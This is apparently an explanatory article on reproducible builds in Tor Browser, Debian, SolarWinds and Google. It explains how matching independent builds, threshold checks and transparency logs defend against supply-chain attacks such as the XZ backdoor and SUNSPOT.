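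A third cause was deliberate randomness. To satisfy FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic software, Firefox's build generated a temporary key, signed the cryptographic libraries with it and discarded the private half. The signatures therefore differed in every build. Perry left the signature files out of the release. He argued that they offered little protection, since an attacker has many ways to intercept the cryptography without changing those libraries.

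In October 2013, Perry could not yet explain one mismatch in the Windows version, where three bytes varied at random. His scripts overwrote them and recalculated the file's checksum. A reply under his account linked to theories about the cause and an apparent fix. The 2014 slides mention uninitialised memory in the Windows build tools as a source of differences, which may have been the explanation. (A program that writes out memory it never filled will include whatever happened to be there.)

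Some speed optimisations make matching builds harder to achieve. In *profile-guided optimization*, developers run a first version of the browser, record which parts of the code it uses most, and compile again using that record. The record depends on the machine and on the websites visited, so two builders would get different ones. Schoen and Perry suggested publishing one record as an official input to the build. The hashes would then match, but every builder would rely on a file that nobody can derive from the source code. They also wanted tools to check such a file for malicious manipulation.

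### From Gitian to rbm

In January 2014, Tor's Nicolas Vigier proposed replacing Gitian with a new tool, which he soon named Reproducible Build Manager, or rbm. His proposal, *tor automation proposals*, criticises Gitian mainly for being inconvenient. Gitian ran only on Ubuntu, repeated much of the same information for Linux, Windows and macOS, and made it difficult to build a single component.

With rbm, each component has its own recipe. The prototype puts the relevant inputs into the name of each compiled file. For the library libevent, the name includes the Git revision, the operating system used for the build and the processor type. If any of these changes, rbm rebuilds libevent; otherwise, it reuses the existing file. Having separate components makes it easier to trace a mismatch to its source.

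Vigier also suggested a database of signed build results, so that a builder could skip compiling components that enough trusted people had already built. This would save time but would have the same drawback as Guix's substitutes.

Tor Browser switched to the build tool rbm with version 7.5, according to Vigier's *Update tool used to build Tor Browser* (2018). The developers now put the date for each release in a configuration file. For version 15.0.12, the Tor Project set it to 6 May 2026 at 16:00, and every builder uses that value instead of the current time.

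### What happens before a release

In 2021, two members of the team built each release and compared the results by hand. In *Questions about Tor reproducibility*, Vigier (2021) wrote that they investigated and fixed any mismatch. The project also publishes instructions for outsiders who want to reproduce a build. Tor Project's *fixup! Bug 40451*, a May 2022 change to the release checklist, lists "Ensure builders have matching builds" as the first step in the signing and publishing section.

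The main change since then is a build on another organisation's computers. Mullvad, a Swedish VPN company, works with the Tor Project on a related browser, Mullvad Browser. In December 2023, a developer added a script that starts a build of either browser on Mullvad's servers and gives the address where the resulting hashes are stored, according to the commit notice *richard pushed to branch maint-13.0 at The Tor Project*.

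The checklist for Tor Browser, as Morgan (2024) revised it in November of that year, asks for builds in three places:

- a Tor Project build machine;
- a developer's own computer;
- Mullvad's servers.

Morgan (2025) was still maintaining the script in June 2025. Tor Project developers have updated the Mullvad Browser checklist for the 15.0 series, and it still includes the instruction to make sure all builds match before signing.

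Under an earlier revision of that checklist, the developers built Mullvad Browser on at least two of the three machines, so both builds could come from within the Tor Project. Tor Project developers changed the requirement to at least one of their own two machines plus the one at Mullvad, so a second organisation now always runs one of the builds. An intruder in Tor's systems would not automatically have access to Mullvad's servers, and a court order against a Tor employee would not automatically cover them.

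However, the builds are not fully independent. A Tor developer starts the Mullvad build with an access token, and all the machines follow the same recipes, so a backdoored compiler in those recipes would affect every build. The team also compares its own results, while Bitcoin Core's builders publish theirs in a common repository where anyone can examine them. Users cannot confirm from a ticked box on a checklist that the comparison took place, so somebody outside the team has to rebuild the release to check.

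### Checking is not enforcing

The builders compare results before the developers sign a release. After that, a user's browser checks the update's signature and installs it. Unless the updater also requires matching results from several builders, it relies entirely on the release key. Anyone with that key can skip the comparison and sign a file that no second builder has seen.

In 2021, Vigier described a safeguard that Tor Browser still lacked. More people would build the browser and publish their results, and the updater would refuse an update until several trusted builders had reproduced it. Similar tools exist for Debian packages. But the Tor Browser team was small and busy, and Vigier gave the idea a low priority.

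This gap matters most in *targeted delivery*, in which an attacker sends one victim a different signed file from the one everybody else gets:

1. The attacker steals the release key or coerces the person who holds it.
2. The attacker adds a backdoor to the browser and signs the result.
3. When the victim's browser asks for an update, the attacker supplies this file from a hacked server or over a connection the attacker controls. Everyone else receives the normal release.

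A person who rebuilds Tor Browser can verify only the copy they downloaded, as Vigier (2018) pointed out in *Reproducible Builds Summit*. If an attacker gives one user a different copy with a valid signature, that user's updater will find the signature valid, even as rebuilders correctly report that their own copies match the source code.

Tor itself offers some protection, because an attacker who can't see who is requesting a file has trouble targeting a particular person. Perry relied on this anonymity to protect rebuilders, who could fetch the source code over Tor. It doesn't protect someone who downloads their first copy of Tor Browser over an ordinary connection.

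### Signatures from several builders

Tor's developers considered three stronger remedies, and only the first is known to have reached users. From 2013, the build scripts produced a list of hashes that each builder could sign separately. If a user requires signatures from three builders, an attacker needs three keys to deceive them.

It was hard to get people to check the signatures because GPG, the usual program for verifying them, could not verify several signatures on one document. Users had to rename and check each signature file by hand. Perry hoped to add support for multiple signatures to Firefox's update process, but the 2014 slides still listed this as future work.

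### Proposal 227: hashes in the Tor consensus

The second idea used a document that every Tor user already needs. A small group of servers, called directory authorities, regularly vote on a list of the computers that make up the network. There were nine authorities in 2013. The result is the *consensus*, which they sign. In proposal 227, Mathewson and Perry (2014), in *Include package fingerprints in consensus documents*, added a line to it for each current release:

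```
package  NAME  VERSION  URL  sha256=HASH
```

At least three authorities had to list a given version, and more than half of those had to give exactly the same line. For example, two lines had to match if three authorities listed the version, and five if all nine did.

After checking an update's ordinary signatures, the browser would look up the update's version in the consensus. It would use that entry to find a small file of update hashes, and would first check the file against the hash in the consensus. If the hashes didn't match, the browser would show an error and refuse to install the update. If the consensus listed other versions in the same series but not this one, the browser would wait.

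To deceive a single victim, an attacker would then need to get a false hash into a document that everyone receives, where the hash would be public, or forge a separate consensus with the keys of several authorities, which is much harder than stealing one release key.

The proposal had two weak points. If the consensus contained no lines for a release series, the browser would fall back on the ordinary signature. The rules also did not require authorities to rebuild anything, so someone could deceive them into listing a bad hash. In reply, Steven compared the proposal with an alternative in which the hashes would be determined by the versions that operators of Tor's relays, the computers that carry its traffic, were running. He thought this would work better against an attacker who could mislead the authorities but did not want to risk distributing the bad version widely.

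The voting code went into version 0.2.6.3-alpha of Tor, the network program, but the authorities never used it. In *Don't include package fingerprints in consensus documents*, Learmonth (2019) found that no vote in an archive of Tor's network data contained a package line, and no known program looked for one. Learmonth proposed removing the feature because unused code can still contain bugs. The Tor Project now marks the proposal as closed, its label for changes it has carried out.

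### Transparency logs

A *transparency log* is a public record that people can add to but not alter unnoticed, and it shows whether everyone gets the same artifact. In the version Vigier outlined in 2018, the developers add the hashes of each new release to the log, and the updater refuses any file whose hash is not in the log. Independent monitors read the log, check that every entry belongs to a known release, and rebuild those releases from source.

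Such logs usually arrange their entries in a *Merkle tree*. The log server hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in a log of 1,024 entries, the server supplies ten hashes, one for each level of the tree. The updater combines them with the hash of the update and checks that the result matches the signed hash. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one.

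An attacker with the release key would have to enter the malicious file in the log before the victim's browser would accept it. Monitors would then find a hash that matches no known release. They might find it too late to protect the victim, but the remaining evidence would be a serious deterrent to an attacker who depends on secrecy.

A dishonest log server could still show the victim a separate version of the log with one extra entry. To catch this, users and monitors need a way to compare the signed values they have received. The consensus in proposal 227 would have made this easier, since everyone is supposed to have the same consensus.

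Tor's Georg Koppen warned in *Reproducible Builds Summit* (2018) that if every update depended on the log, an attacker could block an urgent security fix by flooding the log server with traffic. The project could reduce this risk by packaging the proof with the update, so that users' browsers would not have to contact the log. An attacker could then only delay the developers while they add the new entry.

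Koppen's other objection concerned platform signatures. The developers added Apple's required signature to the macOS version after the builders had compared their files, so the file that users received was not directly linked to the one that rebuilders had reproduced. Windows signatures caused less trouble. Attaching detached signatures to the rebuilders' own copies, as Bitcoin Core's builders do, would restore the link. Until Tor has an equivalent step for macOS, a log entry for the shipped file would be of little use to a rebuilder.

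## Debian: rebuilding a distribution's published packages

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers maintain, and several others, including Ubuntu, derive from it. Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser are single programs, so a few people can compare the builds of every release. Debian's next version has more than 37,000 *source packages*, each containing one project's source code and Debian's instructions for compiling it, and new versions of packages arrive every day. That is too much to compare by hand, so a service called reproduce.debian.net compares the builds automatically after Debian has published the packages.

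### The .buildinfo file

Debian's build machines compile each source package into one or more *binary packages*, the files that users install. For every build, the machine also writes a `.buildinfo` file that records how it made them. Here is a shortened, invented example:

```
Source: hello
Version: 2.12-1
Architecture: amd64
Checksums-Sha256:
 9b1c...e07a 54120 hello_2.12-1_amd64.deb
Build-Path: /build/reproducible-path/hello-2.12
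Installed-Build-Depends:
 binutils (= 2.44-3),
 gcc-14 (= 14.2.0-19),
 libc6-dev (= 2.41-12)
Environment:
 SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH="1735689600"
```

The checksum is the hash of the finished package. `Installed-Build-Depends` lists the exact version of every package present during the build, often more than a hundred. Without that list, someone who rebuilt the program a month later would use a newer compiler and probably get a different file.

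An intruder who controls the build machine can falsify the `.buildinfo` file, but this achieves little. A rebuilder who follows the false instructions must still produce the altered package, and unmodified source code and tools won't produce it. However, the intruder could perhaps list an old library with a known security hole, since Debian did once publish that library.

### Rebuilding a published package

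Holger Levsen, a Debian developer who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, described the process in a talk in Hamburg on 9 May (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). Each tool hands over to the next:

1. `rebuilderd` watches Debian's archive and assigns each published package to a worker machine.
2. The worker runs `debrebuild`, which reads the package's `.buildinfo` file.
3. `debootsnap` finds the listed versions of the dependencies. Debian's main servers drop old versions, so they have to come from an archive of past snapshots.
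4. `mmdebstrap` installs those versions in a fresh, minimal Debian system.
5. `sbuild` compiles the source package there.
6. `rebuilderd` compares the result with the package on Debian's servers, bit for bit.

The new environment differs from the old one in some ways. Debian's release team, which decides what goes into the next version, lists the differences it expects in a document titled *Reproducible Builds*. Some are unavoidable, such as the time, the processor model and the order in which the disk returns files. Others come from the tools. For example, Debian's build machines have the package installer `apt`, but the `.buildinfo` file doesn't mention it, so the rebuilder's system lacks it. If a build uses `apt` without declaring it as a dependency, the original build succeeds and the rebuild fails. In June 2026, version 13 of the compiler GCC failed to rebuild for this reason, not because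 of tampering.

### Tests that vary the environment on purpose

An older service, tests.reproducible-builds.org, has tested Debian packages since 2015. It builds each package twice, deliberately changing conditions such as the date or the language settings between builds. It then compares the two results with each other, but not with the package that users download.

An undated Reproducible Builds table for forky, the codename of Debian's next version, lists 35,675 of 37,469 source packages (95.2%) as reproducible in these tests on ordinary PCs. Another 1,279 produced different files, and 376 failed to build.

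The two services can give different results for the same package. If a program contains the name of the directory where it was compiled, reproduce.debian.net gets a match because it uses the directory from the `.buildinfo` file, while a test that builds in two different directories gets a mismatch. Only the reproduce.debian.net result concerns the file on users' computers, but the mismatch is useful to developers who want to remove the dependence on the directory. By Levsen's count, developers have fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs in Debian packages.

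Some Debian developers call the newer check "easy" because it closely copies the original conditions. Paul Gevers of the release team replied to them in *Re: bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026). He agreed that the older service is the harder test, but argued that users need to know whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When two packages differ, their hashes don't show why, so Debian's developers compare the packages with a program called diffoscope. A Debian package is an archive that contains further compressed archives, which contain programs, manuals and images. Diffoscope unpacks each layer in both copies until it reaches the files that differ. It then converts them to something readable, for example by turning machine instructions into assembly language, and prints the differing lines.

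The report sometimes doesn't show why two builds differ. Linkers often compute a number from a program's contents, called a *build ID*, and store it in the program. Debian then moves the program's debugging information into a separate package. If the two builds differed only in the debugging information, the main package shows different build IDs but not the cause. Gevers says the automated comparison doesn't currently cover the debugging packages, so a maintainer has to check them by hand.

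Maintainers get some help with common causes of unreproducible builds. The "reason" pages on reproduce.debian.net now link to a collection of categorized problems, and people added 25 package reviews to it in one month, according to a monthly report by Reproducible Builds (2026).

### What the percentages count

Debian divides its packages into *suites*. New uploads go to unstable, and those that pass checks move to testing, currently codenamed forky. Trixie is the stable version that most users run. It has separate suites for security fixes and for *backports*, newer versions of selected programs that users can choose to install.

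Levsen gave these figures in May. "amd64" covers packages compiled for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers, and "arch:all" covers packages that are the same for every processor, such as scripts and documentation.

| Suite | amd64, reproduced | Bad source packages | arch:all, reproduced | Bad source packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unstable | 97.6% | 469 | 98.0% | 515 |
| forky | 97.2% | 512 | 98.3% | 419 |
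| trixie | 95.6% | 803 | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie-proposed-updates | 85.0% | 19 | 91.6% | 9 |
| trixie-backports | 83.5% | 32 | 79.5% | 53 |
| trixie-security | 82.7% | 15 | 82.9% | 17 |

Each percentage is the share of a suite's packages, for one processor type, that the service has rebuilt bit for bit. All packages count equally, whether an obscure game or the compiler. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports 23,728 good packages for forky, or just over 98%. The article presents this as the figure for all processor types together, but it fits the arch:all row, since 23,728 good and 419 bad packages make 98.3%.

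The remaining packages include more than mismatches. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* explains that `rebuilderd` labels packages good, bad or unknown, and that "bad" includes builds that failed. Packages still waiting for a rebuild also seem to lower the percentage. On riscv64, a newer type of processor, only 91.6% of forky was good in May, yet it had fewer bad source packages than amd64 (338 against 512), so a long rebuild queue could explain the low percentage, but mismatches can't.

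Trixie's figure has hardly moved since 2025, when Debian's Joost van Baal-Ilić reported that it had passed 95% on amd64. This is expected, because Debian changes very little in a stable version after release. Most repairs only reach users with the next version.

A particular computer can have a higher or lower share of reproducible packages than its suite. Levsen showed a system on which 97.35% of installed packages were reproducible, all but 60 of 2,268. In June, the standard container image of Debian unstable, a minimal system without a desktop, reached 100%.

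### Why the security figure matters

Trixie-security has only 15 bad packages, compared with 803 in trixie, but it is also a much smaller suite. If the service had rebuilt nearly all of it, 15 failures and a reproducibility rate of 82.7% would imply a total of about 90 packages, so three more failures would lower the rate by over three percentage points. Some of the shortfall might be recent updates still waiting to be rebuilt.

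But Debian urges everyone running trixie to install these packages at once, and many servers do so automatically. Each one replaces a package that may well have been reproducible. A security update would also be a convenient disguise for an attacker's altered program, because administrators have good reason not to wait.

A low figure also makes reproducibility harder to enforce. If a company configured its servers to refuse any package that nobody had reproduced, they would reject about one security update in six. Each time, an administrator would have to choose between leaving a publicly known hole open and making an exception for an unverified file. After the third or fourth exception, people tend to stop looking closely. Raising the security suite from 83% to 99% would probably help such a policy more than gaining the last few percentage points in forky.

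### Keeping new unreproducible packages out

Since 2017, Debian's policy has stated that packages *should* build reproducibly, and maintainers could ignore this without consequences. That changed on 9 May 2026. The release team configured the software that moves packages from unstable to testing so that it now blocks two groups, as Gevers (2026) announced the next day in *bits from the release team*:

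- new packages that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce;
- new versions of packages already in testing, if the earlier version was reproducible and the new one isn't.

Gevers wrote that Debian "must ship reproducible packages", but the rule still lets a package stay in testing if it has always been unreproducible. According to Levsen, the team doesn't yet treat unreproducibility as a release-critical bug, the kind that can get a package removed. Forky, which Linuxiac expects in mid-2027, will therefore probably include some unreproducible packages. Levsen proposes a goal of no unreproducible packages in Debian's main collection for duke, the version after forky.

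The rule also has no effect on security updates for trixie, because they don't pass through testing.

Maintainers can ask for an exception by filing a bug report that explains why they can't fix the problem. The release team can also ignore results for a certain processor type, or exempt a whole class of packages. It at first exempted the small packages that make up Debian's installer, but those exemptions had ended by mid-June.

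Debian publishes a log of Gevers's own overrides. It shows no change to the rule up to 23 November 2026, but it lists dozens of temporary exemptions, most for a single version of a single package. Some had little to do with the package. In one case, the build machine and the rebuilder used different filesystems. In another, the result for one processor type had not arrived, and Gevers decided not to wait.

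Other exemptions covered important software, including several versions of GCC, Python and the Java toolkit OpenJDK. Gevers needed one for GCC 15 in July and another in September. In June he wrote "toolchain randomness?" next to Python and binutils, the package that contains Debian's linker. In September he exempted a version of ggml, a library that runs language models on personal computers and so reads their weights.

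In October, profile-guided optimization caused the same problem in Debian that Tor's developers had met in Firefox. The problem affected rust-coreutils, a new version of basic commands such as `ls` and `cp`. Gevers wrote that the conflict between this optimization and reproducibility needed a broader discussion, and he let the package through in the meantime.

By 23 November, the only standing exemption left in his log was for the Linux kernel. This is probably the worst package to exempt, because the kernel can read the memory of every program on the machine.

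The rule is still an obstacle for an attacker. Someone who has broken into a build machine and altered a package that used to be reproducible can't get it into testing unless a release-team member grants a dated exemption in a public file. The stated reason for an exemption is often just "irc", meaning a chat, which doesn't tell outsiders much. It would be easier to alter a package that has never been reproducible, since nobody would expect its hashes to match.

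### Who runs the rebuilders

In his talk, Levsen counted five or six installations of `rebuilderd` that rebuild Debian packages. He maintains the best-known one, reproduce.debian.net, for the Reproducible Builds project, and he asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" He did not name the operators of the other installations, and asked anyone who runs one to add it to a page on Debian's wiki. In 2025 he set up six new worker machines for `rebuilderd`, each with 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, according to Reproducible Builds (2025).

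At present the release team relies largely on one service, because its rule uses only the results of reproduce.debian.net. This amounts to a threshold rule that requires confirmation from one rebuilder out of one. An attacker who altered a package on Debian's build machine would also need to falsify this service's result, which is harder than breaking into one machine. But a fault at the service could also delay legitimate packages, which is one reason the team needs exemptions.

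The other rebuilders' results can contradict a false one only if someone compares them. Levsen lists this comparison as future work and suggests using transparency logs for it.

Even separate operators run the same rebuilding software, follow the same `.buildinfo` files and, more importantly, install the same compiler, as a binary that Debian compiled earlier. Levsen's service checks the compiler's package too, but it does so using an even older binary, so it could miss a backdoor of the kind Thompson described. Debian's rebuilders lack even the limited protection against this that Bitcoin Core builders get when they compile their whole toolchain from source with Guix.

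### Turning results into an installation rule

The `debian-repro-status` tool looks up a Debian system's installed packages on reproduce.debian.net and prints the share that is reproducible. It changes nothing on the system. Its developer, kpcyrd, who also wrote `rebuilderd`, describes it as a way to judge whether a stricter policy would be practical.

Since June, debian-repro-status has been able to query several rebuilders at once. *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2026) explains why it still doesn't report how many independent parties have reproduced a package. Reproduce.debian.net has one address for amd64 packages and another for arch:all. A user who adds a third address, run by somebody else, has three sources but only two operators. Counting domain names would give the correct number here, but one operator can easily use several domains. Bitcoin Core has the same difficulty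 with builders who may use more than one name.

The stricter policy is the job of another program by the same developer, `repro-threshold`. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, 2025), kpcyrd calls it experimental. It works together with `apt`, Debian's standard installer:

1. The user names *n* rebuilders they trust and chooses a threshold *k*.
2. In the list of addresses from which `apt` gets its packages, the user replaces `https://` with `reproduced+https://`.
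3. When `apt` wants a package, it now asks `repro-threshold` to fetch it.
4. `repro-threshold` asks the chosen rebuilders for their rebuild statements, which use a common format called in-toto.
5. If at least *k* of them confirm that they reproduced this file, `apt` gets the package. Otherwise the installation fails.

This defends against targeted delivery. Tor Browser's updater still lacked such a defence when Vigier described the idea in 2021. An attacker with Debian's signing key could sign an altered package for one victim, but no honest rebuilder would confirm it. The attacker could still offer the victim an old version with a known security hole, because rebuilders may have confirmed that version in good faith.

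The arrangement reduces users' privacy. The chosen rebuilders can see which packages and updates a user is interested in, according to Docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0*. A rebuilder that keeps records would learn which computers haven't yet installed a certain fix, which would help an attacker. Rebuilders could avoid this by publishing all their statements for bulk download.

Debian's *rust-repro-threshold* lists version 0.1.2 of `repro-threshold` in both testing and unstable. Users have to set it up themselves. On Levsen's system, a strict rule would have refused 60 packages at any threshold, because honest rebuilders, however many there are, cannot confirm a package that comes out different each time.

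### What other distributions have learned

The Arch Linux verifier in Lucerne gives some evidence that a second or third rebuilder is useful even if the first one works. Arch already had other installations of `rebuilderd` at the time (the researchers' figures date from November 2023), but the Lucerne machine led the researchers to a packaging error that nobody had noticed. The error affected 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. The researchers also traced a mismatch in fwupd, which updates device firmware, to a timestamp in its source code, and sent its developers a correction.

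None of this was an attack. But Certbot handles private keys and fwupd can replace firmware, so an unexplained mismatch in either could hide a serious one. Removing the harmless cause makes any new mismatch easy to notice.

Malka and Engelen (2026) point out in *Lila* that most existing systems for monitoring reproducibility are centralized and need a lot of computing. They propose spreading the work over many independent participants. Their system is for Nix, the package manager behind the distribution NixOS. Many Nix users already compile packages on their own computers, and Lila adds a small program that runs after each such build. It records the hash of the build recipe and the hashes of the output, signs them with the user's key and sends them to a server that collects everyone's results.

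Nix suits this approach because its recipe fixes all the inputs in advance, whereas a Debian build machine uses whatever versions are current and records them in the `.buildinfo` file. Two people with the same Nix recipe hash have the same dependencies by definition, so they can compare their outputs directly without searching old snapshots.

A trial installation had collected more than 150,000 reports when Malka and Engelen wrote their paper. They cite an earlier study in which over 90% of more than 80,000 Nix packages were reproducible. That study and Levsen's figures cover different software, so we can't use them to judge which distribution does better.

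Lila still has one central server, which can't forge a report without the users' keys but could withhold the one report that differs from the rest. A dedicated rebuilder works through the whole archive, whereas Lila's coverage depends on what people happen to build. A popular program might get dozens of reports and an obscure library none.

### The XZ backdoor

The XZ backdoor, the most serious known attack on Debian's software in recent years, would have passed every check described so far. XZ is a compression program whose library, liblzma, is part of nearly every Linux system. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to the project, became a maintainer and then added the backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

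In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025), Malka explains how the parts fitted together:

1. The malicious machine code was in the project's public Git repository, hidden in compressed files that looked like test data. By itself it did nothing.
2. Like many projects, XZ also published each version as a *release archive*, a compressed file that a maintainer prepares. In this archive, Jia Tan changed a build script, `build-to-host.m4`. The changed lines were not in the repository.
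3. During compilation, the script extracted the hidden code. It first checked that the build was for one of the distributions it targeted, and then linked the code into liblzma.
4. In Debian and some other distributions, the server program for remote logins, `sshd`, loads liblzma indirectly. The hidden code replaced the function that checks a login key, so anyone with the attacker's key could run commands on the machine.

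Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on some Debian unstable machines took half a second too long.

Debian had used the release archive as its source code. A rebuilder would have started from the same archive, run the same script in the same kind of environment and got the same backdoored library. XZ builds reproducibly, so the hashes would have matched, no matter what threshold a user had set.

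A check one step earlier, comparing the release archive with the repository, could have caught the change because the two differed. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson lists poor auditing of such differences among the factors that made the attack possible.

A simple comparison would raise many false alarms, because maintainers routinely add generated files, such as manuals and configuration scripts, to a release archive so that users need fewer tools to compile the program. Jia Tan's lines were in a file of this kind. Josefsson calls checking these files across a whole distribution hard and boring work, and would rather people spent the time on the code in the repository.

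One way to avoid the manual work is to make the release archive itself reproducible. The project publishes instructions for generating the archive from the repository, and anyone can follow them and compare hashes. PostgreSQL's developers already do this for their database. An archive with Jia Tan's extra lines would not have matched one generated from the repository. But each project's maintainers have to set this up, and a malicious maintainer has a strong reason not to.

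Malka proposes that a distribution check a release on its own by compiling the program twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Manuals and configuration scripts can differ between the two sources without changing the compiled program, so an archive that hasn't been tampered with should produce the same files. If the results differ, someone investigates. The program must build reproducibly, or the results would differ even without tampering.

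NixOS builds its first copy of XZ from the release archive because compiling it from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and building autoconf requires XZ. Malka would compile XZ again from the repository once all the tools exist.

This approach has a weakness, because in the third step of the attack the script installed the backdoor only if it detected a distribution that the attacker was targeting. On other distributions it might have left the library unchanged, and the two builds could have matched. The double build is therefore most reliable in the environment the attacker is targeting, so Debian would need to run its own instead of relying on one by NixOS.

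Debian now also has a service for this earlier step. Lucas Nussbaum has announced Debaudit, which checks source packages, according to a Reproducible Builds report reposted on longform.social. It is meant to complement reproduce.debian.net, which does not check them.

If Debian had had such checks in 2024, Jia Tan, as a maintainer, could have put the script into the Git repository too. The archive and the rebuilt library would then both have matched. Anyone following the repository could have seen the change, but that only helps if someone reads it and understands what it does.

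## SolarWinds and Google: checking builds inside one company

Bitcoin Core, Tor Browser and Debian publish their source code, so outsiders can rebuild their programs. Most companies, including AI laboratories, keep much of their source private, so customers can't rebuild the programs and the companies have to check their builds themselves. SolarWinds, which makes network management software, now compiles its products twice and compares the results. Google compiles once, on a heavily protected service, and checks a signed record of the build before letting a program run.

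### How the SolarWinds backdoor got a valid signature

Many organisations monitor their networks with Orion, a SolarWinds product. In October 2019, SolarWinds sent its customers an Orion update that contained test code from intruders, according to Krebs on Security (2021). By February 2020 the intruders were adding a real backdoor, SUNBURST. They did this with a second piece of malware on a build server, which CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses in detail:

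1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server started. Every second, it looked for `MsBuild.exe`, the Microsoft program that runs the compiler.
2. When it found one, it read the program's memory to see whether the server was building Orion.
3. It hashed one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and continued only if this was the version the intruders had prepared for.
4. It saved a copy of the file and put a backdoored version in its place before the compiler read it.
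5. When `MsBuild.exe` finished, it put the original back.

The intruders worked hard to avoid build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. Their hash check in step 3 kept them from inserting code that no longer fitted the rest of the program. They also switched off compiler warnings around their own lines, so nothing unusual appeared in the build log.

SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it as an ordinary update. In an article it sponsored in VentureBeat, the company said the attack had not affected its source code or source control system. A reviewer could have read every line in the repository, and even the files on the build server after the build, without finding the backdoor. According to SecurityWeek, only a few hundred customers seem to have received further malware through the backdoor.

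### Where a second build would have differed

Suppose SolarWinds had also compiled each Orion release on a clean machine, from the same revision of the source:

| Point of comparison | Infected server | Clean machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the repository | Original | Original |
| `InventoryManager.cs` while the compiler reads it | Backdoored | Original |
| `InventoryManager.cs` after the build | Original | Original |
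| Compiled library | Backdoored | Clean |

The compiled libraries would have had different hashes, and comparing them before signing could have stopped the release. If the intruders also added their test code during the build, the comparison could have exposed the intrusion in October 2019, about four months before they began adding the backdoor.

This assumes that two honest builds of Orion would have matched, which is doubtful. The altered file was written in C#, a language for Microsoft's .NET platform. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), a white paper on the company's new build system, describes Microsoft as still working on fully deterministic output for such projects. Engineers would first have had to remove the harmless differences between builds.

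Even with a deterministic build, the two results would have matched if the intruders had infected both machines, put the backdoor into the source repository, or altered a compiler or library that both machines used.

The intruders could also have swapped the file after the comparison but before the signing. CrowdStrike concludes that they understood Orion's build process before they wrote SUNSPOT. They would probably have studied a second builder too, and how much protection it gave would have depended on whether they could reach it with the access they already had.

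### SolarWinds' parallel builds

The company's first remedy, which came with an Orion release on 25 January 2021, was to trace compiled programs back to their source files and compare the hashes of those files with the repository. SolarWinds doesn't explain how it did this, but it may have used the debugging data, where Microsoft's compilers can store a hash of each source file they read. For `InventoryManager.cs`, that would have been the hash of the backdoored version, so the check would have caught SUNSPOT, though not malware that altered the compiled program afterwards.

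SolarWinds then designed a new build system, which produced its first releases in the second half of 2021. It uses Tekton, an open-source framework that runs each build step in a container, a temporary and isolated environment. The system deletes the container after the step, so malware like SUNSPOT can't remain there until the next build.

SolarWinds had over 500 engineers at the time and did not want to rely on all of them to leave the security checks alone. It rejected the commercial services CircleCI and GitHub Actions because developers define every build step in them. In the new system, developers decide what to build but have no control over how the company checks it.

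There are three environments, but only two of them compile anything:

| Environment | What it does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Builds from the repositories on GitHub, and signs a record of each step | Developers and security staff |
| Validation | Repeats the same build with no internet connection | A few operations staff, through audited channels |
| Security | Scans and checks the code | A security team controls its contents |

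Both build environments send their signed records to a shared database. Staff can query it to check whether a given source revision produced the same artifacts in both.

SolarWinds' 2023 information sheet, *Secure by Design*, instead says that the company compares the validation and security environments before release. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the sheet, in which the third environment runs scans. The statement may be a mistake, or the system may have changed.

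The sheet also says that no single person has access to all three environments. But the rule allows one person to have access to both the standard and validation environments, and that person could alter both builds.

For its Database Performance Analyzer, SolarWinds compares only the JAR files, which hold the compiled Java code and are identical from build to build. Customers receive these files inside a Microsoft Installer (MSI) file, which the company says it cannot build deterministically, so it records the MSI file's hash but does not compare it between builds. SolarWinds considers this sufficient because all the code that runs is in the JAR files.

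That argument does not cover custom actions, which are instructions that an MSI file can contain. They run during installation, often with administrator rights, and an intruder could add a malicious one without changing any JAR file. To rule this out, somebody would have to unpack both MSI files and account for every remaining difference, as Debian's developers do with diffoscope.

GitLab, which hosts source code, takes a looser approach. Its handbook page *Reproducible Builds* allows different "similarity scores" for different builds where a full match isn't feasible. A similarity score is a poor measure of security, because a backdoor of a few kilobytes hardly changes the similarity of two 100-megabyte files.

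### What outsiders have confirmed

CrowdStrike examined SUNSPOT directly and published enough technical detail for other researchers to look for it. Its analysis is good evidence about the attack, although CrowdStrike was working for SolarWinds at the time.

The description of the new build system, by contrast, comes from SolarWinds itself. The outside recognition the company cites is a prize from the Cloud Security Awards, not an audit. The 2023 information sheet mentions regular internal audits and penetration tests by outsiders, but gives no results. It also says the company publishes hashes of the components in a build, but hashes, like signatures, don't show that the files match the source.

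In a post on its community site, SolarWinds acknowledged that the maturity of its build process varied from product to product and that it still had gaps to fill. Customers therefore can't assume that every product goes through two matching builds.

### Google: one builder and a check at the start

Google runs Search, Maps and YouTube on Borg, an internal system that distributes programs across its data centres. Borg starts more than four billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

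In December 2019, Google (2019) released a paper on Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB. The system is meant to stop a single employee, or someone with an employee's stolen credentials, from running unapproved code that can reach users' data. The current version of the paper, Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, dates from May 2024. The process works as follows:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and at least one other engineer approves it.
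2. A central service compiles the code in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds.
3. The service produces *provenance*, a signed record of how it made the program. This lists the sources, dependencies, build settings and hashes of the output.
4. When somebody tries to start the program, Borg asks BAB whether the program meets the policy for that service. By default, both the code and its configuration must come from Google's source repository, where changes normally undergo review.
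5. If the program passes, Borg starts it and issues it a certificate. The program uses this to prove its identity to other services, such as the one that stores the data it needs.

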